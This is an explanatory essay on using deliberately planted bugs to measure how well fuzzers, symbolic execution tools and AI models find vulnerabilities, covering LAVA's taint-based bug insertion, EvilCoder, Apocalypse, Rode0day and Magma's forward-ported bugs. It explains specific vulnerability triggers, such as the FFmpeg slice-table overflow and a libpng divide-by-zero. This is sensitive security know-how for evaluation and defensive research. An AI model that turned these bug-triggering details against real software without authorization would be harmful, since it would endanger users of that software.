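# Planted bugs as a substitute for real zero-day discovery tasks

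## Why plant bugs to test tools that look for unknown ones?

A planted bug is a flaw that someone deliberately puts into a program to see whether a tool can find it. Researchers have used planted bugs for years to test automatic bug finders, and they now use them to test AI systems too. These tools are meant to find unknown bugs, but researchers test them on planted ones mainly because nobody has a full list of the bugs in a real program, and without such a list they can't tell how much a tool missed.

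### Vulnerabilities and the tools that find them

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to do harm, for example by crashing a program, reading private data or running their own code. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about when someone finds it. Organic bugs, unlike planted ones, are bugs that developers introduced by accident.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an organic bug that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a widely used library for decoding video. The vulnerability dates from 2010 and went undetected through years of heavy testing. A frame of video in the H.264 format consists of one or more slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. In that table, the number 65,535 means that the block belongs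 to no slice. Real video has a handful of slices per frame, so no slice ever gets that number. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, the last of which is numbered 65,535. The decoder then treats a neighboring block that does not exist as a real one and writes outside its own memory. A frame with that many slices is the bug's trigger, the condition on the input or the program's state that makes the bug take effect.

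Much of that testing was fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and checks for crashes. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual loop. The fuzzer starts from a few sample files, changes one at random, runs the program on the result, keeps the changed file if the run did something interesting, and repeats. For most modern fuzzers, "interesting" means that the run reached new code. Code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of inputs causes to run, is a useful guide, but a fuzzer can run buggy code without triggering the bug. For example, any ordinary video uses FFmpeg's slice table, but almost none has the 65,536 slices in a frame that trigger the bug there.

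A symbolic execution tool treats the input as a set of unknowns, works out which conditions they must meet for the program to take a certain path, and uses a solver to compute an input that meets them. Suppose a bug takes effect only when four bytes of a file have one exact value. A fuzzer that guesses all four at once has a chance of about one in 4.3 billion per try, while a solver can often compute the value directly from the condition. However, the number of possible paths grows very quickly, so these tools tend to get stuck before they reach the deeper parts of a large program.

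Many targets are libraries, which do not run on their own, so testers write a harness, a small program that passes test inputs to the code under test. They also compile in a sanitizer, a set of checks that turn silent errors into visible failures. Without a sanitizer, a tool can trigger a bug without detecting it. Klees and colleagues point out that a read past the end of an array crashes a program only if it reaches memory the program cannot access. A proof of vulnerability is an input that triggers a bug, usually crashing the program. For the FFmpeg flaw, it would be a video file containing the oversized frame.

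AI systems use the same equipment but work more like a human auditor. In Carlini and colleagues' set-up, the model gets a sealed-off copy of the program with its source code and a short request to find a vulnerability. It reads the code, guesses what might be wrong, runs the program to check, and then either submits a bug report with a proof or concludes that there is no bug.

### The missing denominator

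The two most important measures of a bug detector are recall, the share of the bugs known to be present that it finds, and the number of false alarms, which are reports of bugs that do not exist.

Suppose a tool reports 12 new bugs in a program, and all 12 are real. The tool found 92% of the bugs if the program had 13, but only 3% if it had 400, and nobody can tell which from its output. If testers plant 20 bugs in the program, they have ground truth for those bugs, meaning they know which bugs are present, where they are and what triggers them. If the tool then finds 12 of the 20, its recall on the planted bugs is 60%, and the testers can investigate why it missed each of the other eight.

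Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, one of the developers of LAVA, a system that plants bugs automatically, writes in the blog post *How to add a million bugs to a program* that a tool that finds 42 bugs may have found 99% of the total or 1%. *LAVA*, the 2016 paper by Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues that introduced the system, describes how evaluators instead ran several tools and called the one with the most finds the best. This gives a rough ranking but doesn't show whether the winner found nearly all the bugs or hardly any. In OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug that lets a remote attacker crash the machine. Any tool that had checked that code in the meantime had missed the bug, and counting the tool's finds could not have revealed this.

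Without ground truth, even the number of bugs found is unreliable, because a fuzzer produces crashing inputs, and many different inputs can trigger the same bug. Klees and colleagues measured this overcounting on cxxfilt, a small utility that makes compiler-generated names readable. They ran two fuzzers, AFL and its refinement AFLFast, on an old version and collected 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's own rule for removing duplicates counted as distinct. They then ran every input on 812 successive versions of the program and noted which code change stopped each crash. Nine bug fixes accounted for all but about a hundred of the inputs. AFLFast had a large and statistically significant lead in crashing inputs, but only a slight lead in actual bugs, which fell just short of significance (p = 0.066). Klees and colleagues concluded that the primary measure of a fuzzer should be bugs found, checked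 against ground truth, with code coverage second.

False alarms are the easier half of the problem for tools that supply a proof of vulnerability, since anyone can run the proof on a copy of the program with a sanitizer and see whether the program fails. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, sent 112 bug reports to the makers of the Firefox browser and that all were real. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues saw no way to measure false alarms without a lot of manual work when a tool only points to a suspicious line.

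### Where test bugs can come from

To test a bug-finding tool, a tester can hunt for real zero-days, reuse publicly known bugs, or plant new ones.

| | Hunting for zero-days | Reusing public bugs | Planting bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Falling fast, but every find needs checking | Moderate; someone has to rebuild the old program and the trigger | Very low if automatic, higher by hand |
| Supply | Large, total unknown | Only what others have found and published | Thousands in some programs |
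| Realism | Complete | High | Disputed |
| Secrecy | Until disclosure | None | Good, if the bugs are new for each test |
| Recall | Unknown | Known, for bugs that someone has already found | Known, for the planted bugs |

Cost was a large part of the LAVA developers' case for planting bugs in 2016. They put the market price of a new exploitable bug at mid five figures in dollars or more. In a talk on the system, Leek, Hulin and colleagues (2016, *LAVA*) ranked searching for bugs as the most expensive source of test material, with a low yield.

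That part of the argument is much weaker now. Carlini and colleagues spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs over OpenBSD and got several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old bug. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported a single run that confirmed 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, each of which lets an ordinary user take full control of the machine. The model cost $1.2 million to run, or roughly $1,280 per vulnerability according to *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026). Not all of these were zero-days, since a third were already under public discussion, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The cost of running a model is not a market price, but the drop is still very large.

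Checking findings has not become easier to the same degree. A joint pilot by GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Zero-days also make poor shared test material, because the finder cannot responsibly show them to anyone else until they are patched, and once disclosed they are ordinary public bugs. In April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview had found.

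But the more serious problem is that finding zero-days more easily raises the number of known bugs without revealing how many exist. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of CVEs (public identifiers for disclosed vulnerabilities) per release of the Linux kernel held at around 500 for several years and then passed 1,500 in version 7.2, mostly because of AI tools. Thousands more vulnerabilities probably remain in the kernel's roughly 40 million lines of code, but the total is still unknown.

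Public bugs do provide a denominator for a tool's detection rate, since the tester knows which ones are in the old version. But preparing them used to take a lot of work. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues cite a 2004 corpus of fourteen historic bugs that took about six months to build. Each bug came with annotations, inputs that do and do not trigger it, and a buggy and a patched version of the program. Some of the programs were too big for the tools of the day, so the builders wrote miniature versions of a few hundred lines, which lost part of the realism that was the reason for using historic bugs. AI has made this work faster too. In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned 132 of 154 candidate vulnerabilities into working test tasks with a pipeline in which language models did much of the labor and people checked the results.

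Automation cannot make public bugs secret again. They become less useful as tests because toolmakers tune their tools to detect them. Dolan-Gavitt gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that became famous in 2014. Shortly after its discovery, two vendors of code analysis tools, Coverity and GrammaTech, improved their products to detect it. This was good for customers, but it left Heartbleed of little use for estimating what those products would miss next.

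Known bugs go stale for language models without anyone intending it, because advisories, patches and discussions of them end up in the training data. To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues gave six AI agents 20 known vulnerabilities in two forms, one with the software's identity removed and one with it restored. For the anonymous form of Graylog, a log-management application, they renamed the program "operations-console", rewrote the web address that the flaw involves and disguised 13 other details. Across all 20 vulnerabilities, the agents found the flaw in 21.25% of attempts when the software was anonymous and in 40.83% when it was identifiable. All of the flaws were errors in an application's rules about who may do what. The effect may differ in size for memory errors, though I would be surprised if it vanished. Carlini and colleagues said that concern about known bugs appearing in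 training data was a large part of their reason for moving to zero-days.

Another, less discussed problem with public bugs is that somebody managed to find every one of them. For example, *HoF-Bench* (2026) tests how many of 95 public CVEs other models can rediscover, all of which the company AISLE credits to its own AI systems. A high score shows that a model can find what AISLE's systems found, but it is little evidence that the model can find the bugs a zero-day hunter is after, which everyone has missed so far.

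Planting bugs avoids both the secrecy problem and the shortage. Testers add bugs to a real program, called the host program. They can make a fresh set for every test and discard it afterwards, so a tool can't rely on answers from earlier tests. LAVA, which rewrites source code automatically, takes about 15 seconds to put a serious bug into a program of 13,000 lines. Magma, a benchmark for fuzzers, puts naturally occurring bugs that were already fixed back into current code, which makes the test more realistic but means the bugs are no longer secret.

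Planting more bugs gives a more precise estimate of a tool's recall. If the 20 planted bugs in the earlier example are a random sample of the bugs that the testers might have planted, then finding 12 of them is compatible with a true recall between 36% and 81% (a 95% confidence interval). Finding 120 out of 200 narrows that range to between 53% and 67%.

Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues wanted test bugs to be easy to produce in large numbers and to come with an input that proves they exist. They also wanted only a very small fraction of possible inputs to trigger each bug, since otherwise one could find it by simply running the program. For realism, the bugs should occur throughout a program's run and sit among its normal steps and data. These last two requirements are much harder to verify than the others.

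### What the substitution assumes

Suppose the tool that found 12 of 20 planted bugs also found 12 organic bugs in the same program. These counts alone can't show how many organic bugs it missed, because that depends on how hard organic bugs are to find compared with planted ones. If they are equally hard, the tool's recall is 60% on both, so the program had about 20 organic bugs and about 8 remain. If the tool is twice as likely to find a planted bug, its recall on organic bugs is 30%, so the program had about 40 and about 28 remain.

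If the goal is only to find out which of two tools is better, the planted bugs can be too easy, as long as they are equally easy for both tools. But the ranking can be reversed if one tool is good at something that planted bugs happen to require, such as guessing a particular number in a file, while the other is good at something that only organic bugs require.

Dolan-Gavitt calls the realism of planted bugs "a tricky and contentious point", and says the aim for LAVA is bugs that require "essentially the same reasoning about program behavior" as any others. Whether a given set of planted bugs achieves this is an empirical question about transfer, meaning how well results on planted bugs predict results on organic ones. Anyone who treats a score on planted bugs as a measure of zero-day discovery is assuming that finding both kinds of bug takes the same ability to a similar degree.

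## How does LAVA add thousands of bugs to a real program?

LAVA (Large-scale Automated Vulnerability Addition) edits the source code of a C program so that a few chosen bytes of input can corrupt the program's memory. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues also tried a simpler method on bash, a program that runs typed commands on Linux. They replaced strncpy, a function that limits how much text it copies, with strcpy, which has no limit, and bash crashed immediately. Edits of this kind can also have no effect, and there is no easy way to tell which input, if any, reaches the newly unsafe code.

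Neither outcome meets the developers' five requirements for test bugs. The bugs had to be plentiful, occur throughout a program's run, sit among its normal steps and data, come with a proof and have very few triggering inputs. The edit to bash failed because every input triggered it, and an edit that no input reaches can't come with a proof. LAVA avoids both problems by starting from a sample input that the program handles correctly. It then changes the program and the input together, so that the changed input triggers the bug while the original still works.

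### Finding input that the program ignores

LAVA runs the program on the sample input inside PANDA, an emulator that can record and replay everything a computer does. Each byte of the input gets its own label. When the program copies a byte, the label goes with it, and a value computed from several bytes carries all their labels. This tracking, called dynamic taint analysis, covers the operating system and libraries as well as the program, so labels don't get lost when data passes through them. LAVA also inserts queries into the source code before and after function calls to record the labels on each variable involved. The queries link what happens in the emulated processor to a named variable on a particular line.

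From the labels LAVA computes two numbers. The taint compute number (TCN) is the depth of the calculation that leads from the input to a value. A direct copy of input bytes has a TCN of 0, and when the program combines two values x and y, the result has

TCN(result) = 1 + max(TCN(x), TCN(y)).

The liveness of an input byte is the number of branches the byte has helped to decide so far. A branch is a point where the program chooses between two paths. Changing a byte with a liveness of 0 should leave the program on the same path.

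Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues show both measures for `file`, a utility that identifies a file's type, as it examines the Linux program `ls`. Bytes 28 to 32 of `ls` give the position of a table that `file` does not use, and they played no part in any branch or calculation. Bytes 19 and 20 specify the processor that `ls` runs on, which `file` has to report, so their liveness became high after about 55 million instructions. The specification of the format marks bytes 10 to 16 as unused, but `file` used them in several branches, so measuring what a program does with its input is safer than trusting the documentation.

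LAVA selects variables called DUAs, whose bytes are dead (low liveness), uncomplicated (low TCN) and available at that point in the run. An attacker can set a DUA to almost any value by editing the input file, and the program will still run as before, so DUAs are well suited for building bug triggers.

### From spare data to a working bug

LAVA next pairs each DUA with an attack point, a place later in the run where that data could do damage. The original LAVA uses the arguments of function calls as attack points. If an argument is a pointer (the address of some data) or a whole number, adding a large value to it may make the program read or write outside the memory it should use. *Chaff Bugs* (Hu, Hu and Dolan-Gavitt, 2018) adapts LAVA to fill programs with harmless decoy bugs that waste attackers' time. This version can create an attack point anywhere along the run once the trigger data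 is available.

The DUA and the attack point are often in different functions. LAVA then adds a call to lava_set, which saves the DUA's value in a shared variable, and a call to lava_get, which retrieves it at the attack point. It also adds a guard, a condition that lets the value do damage only if it equals a chosen constant. Finally, LAVA compiles the program, writes the constant into the right bytes of the sample input and runs the program on that input. The bug counts as validated if the program stops with an error code for a memory fault.

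Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues illustrate the method with a short function, `foo`, which takes two pointers, `s` and `d`, and three numbers from the input. The number `a` comes from bytes 0 to 3, `b` from bytes 4 to 7 and `n` from bytes 8 to 11.

| Line of the function | What it does | Effect on LAVA's measures |
|---|---|---|
| `int c = a+b;` | Adds two input numbers | TCN of `c` becomes 1 |
| `if (a != 0xdeadbeef) return;` | Leaves the function unless `a` has one exact value | Liveness of bytes 0–3 becomes 1 |
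| `for (int i=0; i<n; i++) c+=s[i];` | Adds `n` further numbers to `c` | TCN of `c` becomes n + 1; liveness of bytes 8–11 becomes n |
| `memcpy(d,s,n+c);` | Copies data from `s` to `d` | None; this is the attack point |

By the last line, `a` and `n` have both decided branches, so changing them could send the program down another path. The variable `c` is the result of a long calculation and therefore hard to control. But `b` is still a direct copy of bytes 4 to 7, and those bytes have decided nothing, so `b` is the DUA. It is also still accessible at the attack point, so no helper functions are necessary. LAVA only has to replace the first argument of `memcpy`, the destination `d`, with

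`d+(b==0x6c617661)*b`.

In C, a comparison has the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. For almost every value of `b`, the expression adds 0 to `d`, and the copy goes where it always did. If `b` equals 0x6c617661, the expression adds that number, about 1.8 billion, and the program writes far outside the intended memory. Four bytes can hold about 4.3 billion different values, and only this one makes the comparison true. (Its bytes are the character codes for "lava".)

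The trigger is a single four-byte value, though, and many files could contain it. They would also need 0xdeadbeef in bytes 0 to 3, or the function would return before reaching `memcpy`. The sample input already meets that condition and passes all of the program's other checks before the bug, because LAVA only uses attack points that it has seen the program reach. A fuzzer that starts from the same file therefore has an input that passes these checks, which is one reason LAVA bugs tend to lie near the main path, the code that fuzzers reach quickly from their starting inputs.

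LAVA added a bug to the program `file` in which code in one source file saves the first four bytes of the input and code in another misuses them. A tester can trigger the bug by overwriting the first four bytes of a copy of `ls` with "lava". The check that guards the bug accepts "lava" in either byte order, so two of the 4.3 billion possible four-byte values work.

The form of the guard strongly affects how easily a fuzzer can trigger the bug. If the program compared the four bytes one at a time, each correct byte would reach a little new code, and a coverage-guided fuzzer could keep that input and move on to the next byte. The fuzzer would have to try at most 256 values for each byte, instead of up to 4.3 billion for all four together. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues recommended a variety of trigger mechanisms for any full evaluation, but most of their own bugs compared all four bytes at once.

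### How many bugs fit into a program

The developers tried LAVA on four programs of very different sizes: `file`, bash, readelf, which displays the structure of compiled programs, and tshark, which analyzes network traffic. For each program, they used a single sample input and tested 2,000 randomly chosen potential bugs.

| | file | readelf | bash | tshark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of C code | 10,809 | 21,052 | 98,871 | 2,186,252 |
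| DUAs | 631 | 3,849 | 3,832 | 9,853 |
| Attack points | 114 | 266 | 604 | 1,037 |
| Potential bugs | 17,518 | 276,367 | 447,645 | 1,240,777 |
| Validated, of 2,000 tried | 774 | 1,064 | 192 | 354 |
| Yield | 38.7% | 53.2% | 9.6% | 17.7% |
| Seconds per test | 16 | 354 | 153 | 542 |

At these yields, the four programs could hold roughly 400,000 working bugs. Nobody has built them all, because each test requires recompiling the program, and testing every potential bug in tshark one at a time would take about 21 years.

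The numbers are so large because LAVA counts pairs of DUAs and attack points. The 631 DUAs and 114 attack points in `file` could form up to 71,934 pairs, and in 17,518 of these the attack point comes after the DUA and the bytes are still usable. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues count two bugs as different if an automatic tool would have to analyze them differently, which they argue is true even when the bugs use the same input bytes at different places in the program. This is reasonable for a tool that has to work out how data gets from one place to another, but a thousand LAVA bugs are not a thousand independent tests, since many share a source or a target.

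The taint measures predicted quite well which potential bugs would work. Across the four programs, 51.9% of potential bugs worked when both TCN and liveness were below 10, and none worked with a TCN of 10 or more. High liveness lowered the success rate less than the developers expected. Even when the bytes used had influenced over 1,000 branches, 11.9% of potential bugs worked.

The single sample input limited where bugs could go. Potential bugs involved 11 source files (58%) in `file` and 44 (31%) in bash, but only 9.6% of the source files in tshark, because most of tshark's code handles unusual network protocols that did not occur in the sample.

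### How the developers measured realism

There was no standard measure of realism for planted bugs, so Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues devised three: how far through its run the program was when it reached the DUA, how far through it was when it reached the attack point, and the ratio of the first to the second. Both DUAs and attack points occurred throughout the run, with more near the beginning and end. For a large share of potential bugs, the ratio was close to 1. They considered these bugs highly realistic because LAVA's artificial data flow covers only the stretch between the two points, which is short for these bugs.

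The ratio makes bugs that occur late in a run look better than they are. If a program reaches the DUA after 54.45 million instructions and the attack point after 55 million, the ratio is 0.99, but 550,000 instructions lie between them. More importantly, all three measures describe only position in time, so they don't cover what kind of mistake the bug is, what condition triggers it or how it looks in the source code. Organic bugs rarely consist of a comparison with an arbitrary constant that serves no other purpose in the program. *How to add a million bugs to a program* acknowledges that LAVA's bugs don't look like natural programming mistakes and that a person reviewing the code would very likely spot them. This matters for AI systems that read source code, though it mattered little for fuzzers, which don't.

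*An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (2020) compared 2,669 artificial bugs, from two LAVA collections and DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, with 80 real memory-corruption vulnerabilities, a comparison that these measures leave out. It found that the two groups still differed significantly.

### The first test sets: LAVA-1 and LAVA-M

Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues built two collections of planted bugs and ran two well-known tools on them, a coverage-guided fuzzer and a symbolic execution tool. They withheld the tools' names because they considered the evaluation preliminary.

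LAVA-1 consists of 69 copies of `file` with one bug in each. In 59 of them, the bug is triggered when a four-byte number from the input falls within a certain range. The developers varied the size of the range to vary the difficulty. The other ten have "knob-and-trigger" bugs, in which two bytes must match a constant exactly, while another two control how far the program writes past the end of its memory and must be large enough to cause trouble. Each tool had five hours per bug.

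| Values that trigger the bug | Share of possible values | Bugs | Found by fuzzer | Found by symbolic execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 12 | 0% | 8% |
| 128 | 1 in 34 million | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 16,384 | 1 in 262,144 | 11 | 9% | 9% |
| 2.1 million | 1 in 2,048 | 14 | 79% | 21% |
| 268 million | 1 in 16 | 12 | 75% | 0% |
| Knob-and-trigger | Below 1 in 65,536 | 10 | 20% | 10% |

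The fuzzer found 23 of the 69 bugs and the symbolic execution tool found six. The fuzzer's results follow the odds of guessing a suitable value. The developers noted that random changes to each byte could quickly hit the widest ranges, so these bugs hardly test anything. The width of the range should make little difference to the symbolic execution tool, because a solver can compute an exact value about as easily as one from a wide range. That tool was limited by how deep into the program it could get. With only six finds, the variation between its rows is probably mostly chance.

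LAVA-M puts many bugs into each program at once, which is closer to how people use bug-finding tools. The developers chose four small programs from coreutils, the standard set of Linux command-line utilities. They had to drop range and knob bugs because they interfered with each other, so every remaining bug requires an exact four-byte value to trigger it. Each tool had five hours to find bugs in each program.

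| Program | Found by fuzzer | Found by symbolic execution | Found by at least one | Planted bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniq | 7 | 0 | 7 | 28 |
| base64 | 7 | 9 | 14 | 44 |
| md5sum | 2 | 0 | 2 | 57 |
| who | 0 | 18 | 18 | 2,136 |
| Total | 16 | 27 | 41 | 2,265 |

Together the tools found 1.8% of the bugs, but this figure mostly reflects the results for `who`, which lists the users logged in to a computer and has 94% of the bugs. It reads a file full of unused fields, so LAVA found many DUAs in it. In the other three programs, the tools found 23 of 129 bugs, or 18%. All 18 bugs found in `who` relied on two DUAs, and many bugs there share an attack point. After the symbolic execution tool has found one bug at an attack point, nothing directs it to look for others there, since they lead to no new code. Its recall in `who` therefore depends heavily on how LAVA counts bugs.

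The two tools found only two bugs in common. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues called this a very promising sign that LAVA's bugs do not favor one method. But in three of the four programs one tool found nothing, so no overlap was possible. In md5sum, for example, the symbolic execution tool never got past the first call to the hash function. Both tools found bugs in base64, but the overlap of two is about what chance would produce if each had found its bugs at random.

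These results are from 2016, and fuzzers soon improved. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues found in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2021) that the newer fuzzers Angora and Eclipser could each find most LAVA-M bugs within two hours. The older AFL could too when it had a dictionary, a list of constants taken from the compiled program. They concluded that researchers should stop using LAVA-M to evaluate fuzzers.

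### What LAVA cannot plant

The original LAVA works only on C source code for Linux and plants only buffer overflows, which are reads or writes outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. Its developers thought the method could extend to other languages and to other bugs triggered by attacker-controlled data, such as use-after-free errors, in which a program uses memory it has already freed. They were not hopeful about logic errors, flaws in cryptography or side channels (leaks through things like timing). A logic error such as an access rule that lets the wrong person read a file does not depend on moving a spare value to a dangerous place.

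LAVA also adds some bugs by accident. When it copies a DUA, it does not check whether the variable is safe to read at that point, so the added code sometimes reads through a pointer that has no valid value yet. The tools under test found some of these bugs, which were missing from the ground truth, and Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues had to remove them and repeat the runs. Hu and colleagues later restricted their version of LAVA to fully initialized variables, which avoids much of this problem.

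### A known trigger or a free choice of place

LAVA follows a recorded run, so it can supply a triggering input for every validated bug, but it cannot put bugs into code that its sample inputs never reach. *EvilCoder* (Pewny and Holz, 2020) describes a system, first presented in 2016, with the opposite strengths. The system analyzes the source code without running the program. It finds sensitive operations, such as copying a block of memory, traces their data back to something an attacker controls, and looks for safety checks along the way. Then it weakens or removes a check.

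Suppose a program reads a length from a file, stops if the length exceeds 256, and otherwise copies that many bytes into a 256-byte buffer. EvilCoder could change the limit to 512. Ordinary files would still work, but a file that gives a length of 300 would make the program write past the end of the buffer. This looks much more like a human mistake than a LAVA bug does, since programmers forget checks and get limits wrong. While developing EvilCoder, Pewny and Holz sometimes couldn't find a check to remove because the code was already vulnerable.

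EvilCoder is limited by the number of places where attacker-controlled data reaches a sensitive operation. Pewny and Holz found 158 distinct connections of this kind in the image library libpng, 30 in busybox (a collection of small Linux utilities), and 22 each in the download tool wget and the file server vsftpd. Each connection allows several routes and several edits, so they estimated at least a hundred bugs per program.

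The bigger drawback is that EvilCoder does not produce inputs that trigger its bugs. An edit may be harmless because another condition in the program rules out the dangerous value. Pewny and Holz argue that a check nothing could violate would be superfluous, but they acknowledge that cautious programmers do add such checks. They tested one case in depth, a libpng vulnerability from 2004 that the maintainers had fixed by adding a check on a length. EvilCoder traced the length through ten functions in five files and disabled the check, which brought back a bug known to be exploitable. This shows that the method can produce a serious bug, but not how often it does. If EvilCoder makes 100 edits and a tool finds 40 bugs among them, the tool's recall could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, since any number of the other 60 edits may be harmless.

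*Bug Synthesis* (Roy, Pandey and colleagues, 2018) introduced Apocalypse, a tool that keeps the guaranteed trigger but is meant to make the bug harder to reach. Like LAVA, it works along a path for which it has an input, though it can also find paths itself by symbolic execution. It then spreads the trigger over several points on the path. In the paper's example, the added code keeps a number called `state`, which starts at 16. If one existing variable is smaller than another at a certain line, `state` becomes 6. A second comparison, in a different function, changes 6 to 19, and two more change it to 21 and then to 30, at which point the program crashes. An input triggers the bug only if all four comparisons hold in the right order.

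Apocalypse picks the comparisons by trial and error. It proposes a comparison between existing program variables, estimates by sampling how many inputs would satisfy the whole chain, and keeps the comparison if that number falls. With this search, the fuzzer AFL took about 390 times as long to find the bugs in a small aircraft collision-avoidance program.

Roy and colleagues used Apocalypse to plant four bugs in each of 30 coreutils programs and gave AFL and the symbolic execution tool KLEE an hour per program. AFL found 38% of the bugs and KLEE 31%, while 47% escaped both. On nine of the programs they also tried LAVA's bugs, of which KLEE found 80% and AFL 41%. Of Apocalypse's bugs in the same nine programs, KLEE found 30% and AFL 47%. Roy and colleagues take the smaller gap between the two tools as evidence that their bugs are more natural, but this assumes that organic bugs are about equally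 hard for KLEE and AFL, which they did not test. KLEE also needed around 240 times as many tests to find Apocalypse's bugs as to find bugs that people had planted by hand in the collision-avoidance program. This shows that Apocalypse's bugs are clearly harder to find, but not that they are more realistic.

### Rode0day and the later versions of LAVA

Fixed collections like LAVA-M lose value once toolmakers know them. Leek (2016) proposed supplying developers with freshly planted bugs on demand and grading their results automatically, in *Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition and the Search for Truth*. The proposal became Rode0day, a monthly bug-finding competition that started in May 2018. According to Fasano, one of its organizers, the competition used thousands of planted bugs in more than 50 programs and tested 35 bug finders in its first year.

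Many of Rode0day's bugs came from newer versions of LAVA. In *Adding diversity and realism to LAVA, a vulnerability addition system*, Sridhar (2018) developed ways to make the planted data flow more complex and to add fake bugs that make the real ones harder to pick out. In what Bundt and colleagues call data-flow mode, LAVA keeps the trigger value in a local array instead of a global variable and passes the array's address from function to function, as ordinary programs do with their data. A tool then has to follow the value through a chain of calls.

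Bundt and colleagues also replaced the comparison with a single constant. Their triggers combine three values from the input, x, y and z, with a constant C that is different for each bug, in one of three equations:

- z = C × (x + y)
- x × y = z + C
- C = (x + 2) × (y + 3) × (z + 1)

If C is 1,000, for example, the values x = 50, y = 30 and z = 500 satisfy the second equation. These bugs should be harder to find than the old ones because copying a constant from the program into the input is no longer enough, although some choices of x, y and z reduce the problem to the old one. They are not necessarily rarer. For any x and y, each of the first two equations has exactly one four-byte solution for z, so random values still have about a one in 4.3 billion chance of satisfying it.

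Bundt and colleagues studied 16 Rode0day programs containing 978 planted bugs. Only about one in seven bugs used three values, so most still had the simple kind of trigger. Thirteen of the programs had LAVA bugs with known triggers, and five of those programs used data-flow mode. One other program had four bugs from Apocalypse, and another had four written by hand.

The remaining program, a JPEG decoder, had 97 "coverage bugs", which are LAVA's own attempt to place bugs more freely. To plant them, LAVA takes a large set of inputs, often from an earlier fuzzing run, and puts bugs just beyond the code those inputs reach. The bugs need no guard because reaching them is enough to trigger them. But no known input reaches them, and for some, none may exist. The fuzzers found one of the 97 in all of Bundt and colleagues' experiments, which took more than 80 years of processor time across all the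 programs. Without triggering inputs, there is no way to tell how many of the other 96 they could have found.

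## How does Magma put real, already fixed bugs back into current code?

Magma is a benchmark for fuzzers made of real programs in which researchers have undone old bug fixes. Programmers introduced these bugs during ordinary development, so Magma avoids the complaint that no programmer would write them. *Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer, 2020) started with 118 bugs in seven widely used programs, including the image library libpng, the encryption library OpenSSL and the database SQLite.

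Magma puts fixed bugs back into a current release instead of using an old release that still has them. Using the old release would take less work, but HexHive, the research group at EPFL in Switzerland that maintains Magma, points out that a list of the old release's bugs may be incomplete. A current release has fixes for all the known bugs, so the only known bugs in Magma's copy are the ones that the testers put back. The copy may still have unknown bugs.

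### From a fix back to a bug

Forward-porting means putting a fixed bug back into a newer version of the program by undoing its fix. Magma's developers do this by hand. They start from a bug report, find the change that fixed the bug, and work out which lines of that change to undo. One change may fix several bugs, so undoing all of it would add unintended bugs. A fix may also be spread over several changes because the first attempt missed some cases. For about a third of Magma's bugs, the fix involves more than one block of code.

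The developers then work out what triggers the bug from the fix and from the discussion in the bug report. They write the trigger as a condition and insert a check, called a canary, just before the point where the bug can do damage. The canary records whether the condition holds.

One of Magma's bugs, AAH001, is a vulnerability from 2018 in libpng. To limit how much image data it will accept, libpng calculates roughly how many bytes one row of the image takes up:

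row_factor = width × channels × bytes per channel + 1 (+ 6 if the image is interlaced)

libpng then divides 4,294,967,295, the largest number that fits into 32 bits, by row_factor and compares the result with the image's height. Up to version 1.6.34, it calculated row_factor in 32 bits, where adding 1 to the largest number gives 0. For example, a file can describe an ordinary color image, with three one-byte channels and no interlacing, that is 1,431,655,765 pixels wide. Three times that width is exactly 4,294,967,295, so adding 1 makes row_factor 0, and libpng divides by zero.

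Kaya (2018) reproduces the fix in *libpng*. The fix converts the width and the number of channels to a larger type, which has 64 bits on most modern machines, before multiplying them. The result for the malicious file is then 4,294,967,296 instead of 0, so the division is harmless. Removing the two conversions is enough to bring the bug back. The trigger condition is `row_factor == 0`, and the canary has to go between the calculation and the division.

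Magma's canaries have no branches, because an `if` statement could help a coverage-guided fuzzer by giving it new code to reach when the trigger condition is true. A condition with several parts would help it more, since compilers usually turn one into several branches, which the fuzzer could satisfy one at a time. Instead, each time a canary runs, it adds 1 to a count of how often the program reached that point, and adds the value of the condition (1 if true, 0 if false) to a second count. A separate program reads both counts every few seconds.

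Canaries stop counting once a run has triggered its first bug, because that bug may leave the program in a state it could not otherwise reach. Hazimeh and colleagues give an example in which a program copies a text of 16 characters into a 16-byte buffer. The zero byte that marks the end of the text lands in the adjacent number, the text's length, and changes it from 16 to 0. The program then divides by the length, which is a second bug that only an empty text should trigger, so Magma counts only the overflow. This rule prevents such false counts, but a fuzzer gets no credit for a bug if its inputs always trigger another one first.

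### Reached, triggered and detected

A fuzzer reaches a bug when it makes the program run the faulty code. It triggers the bug when the trigger condition is also true at that point, and it detects the bug when it notices that something went wrong, usually because the program crashed.

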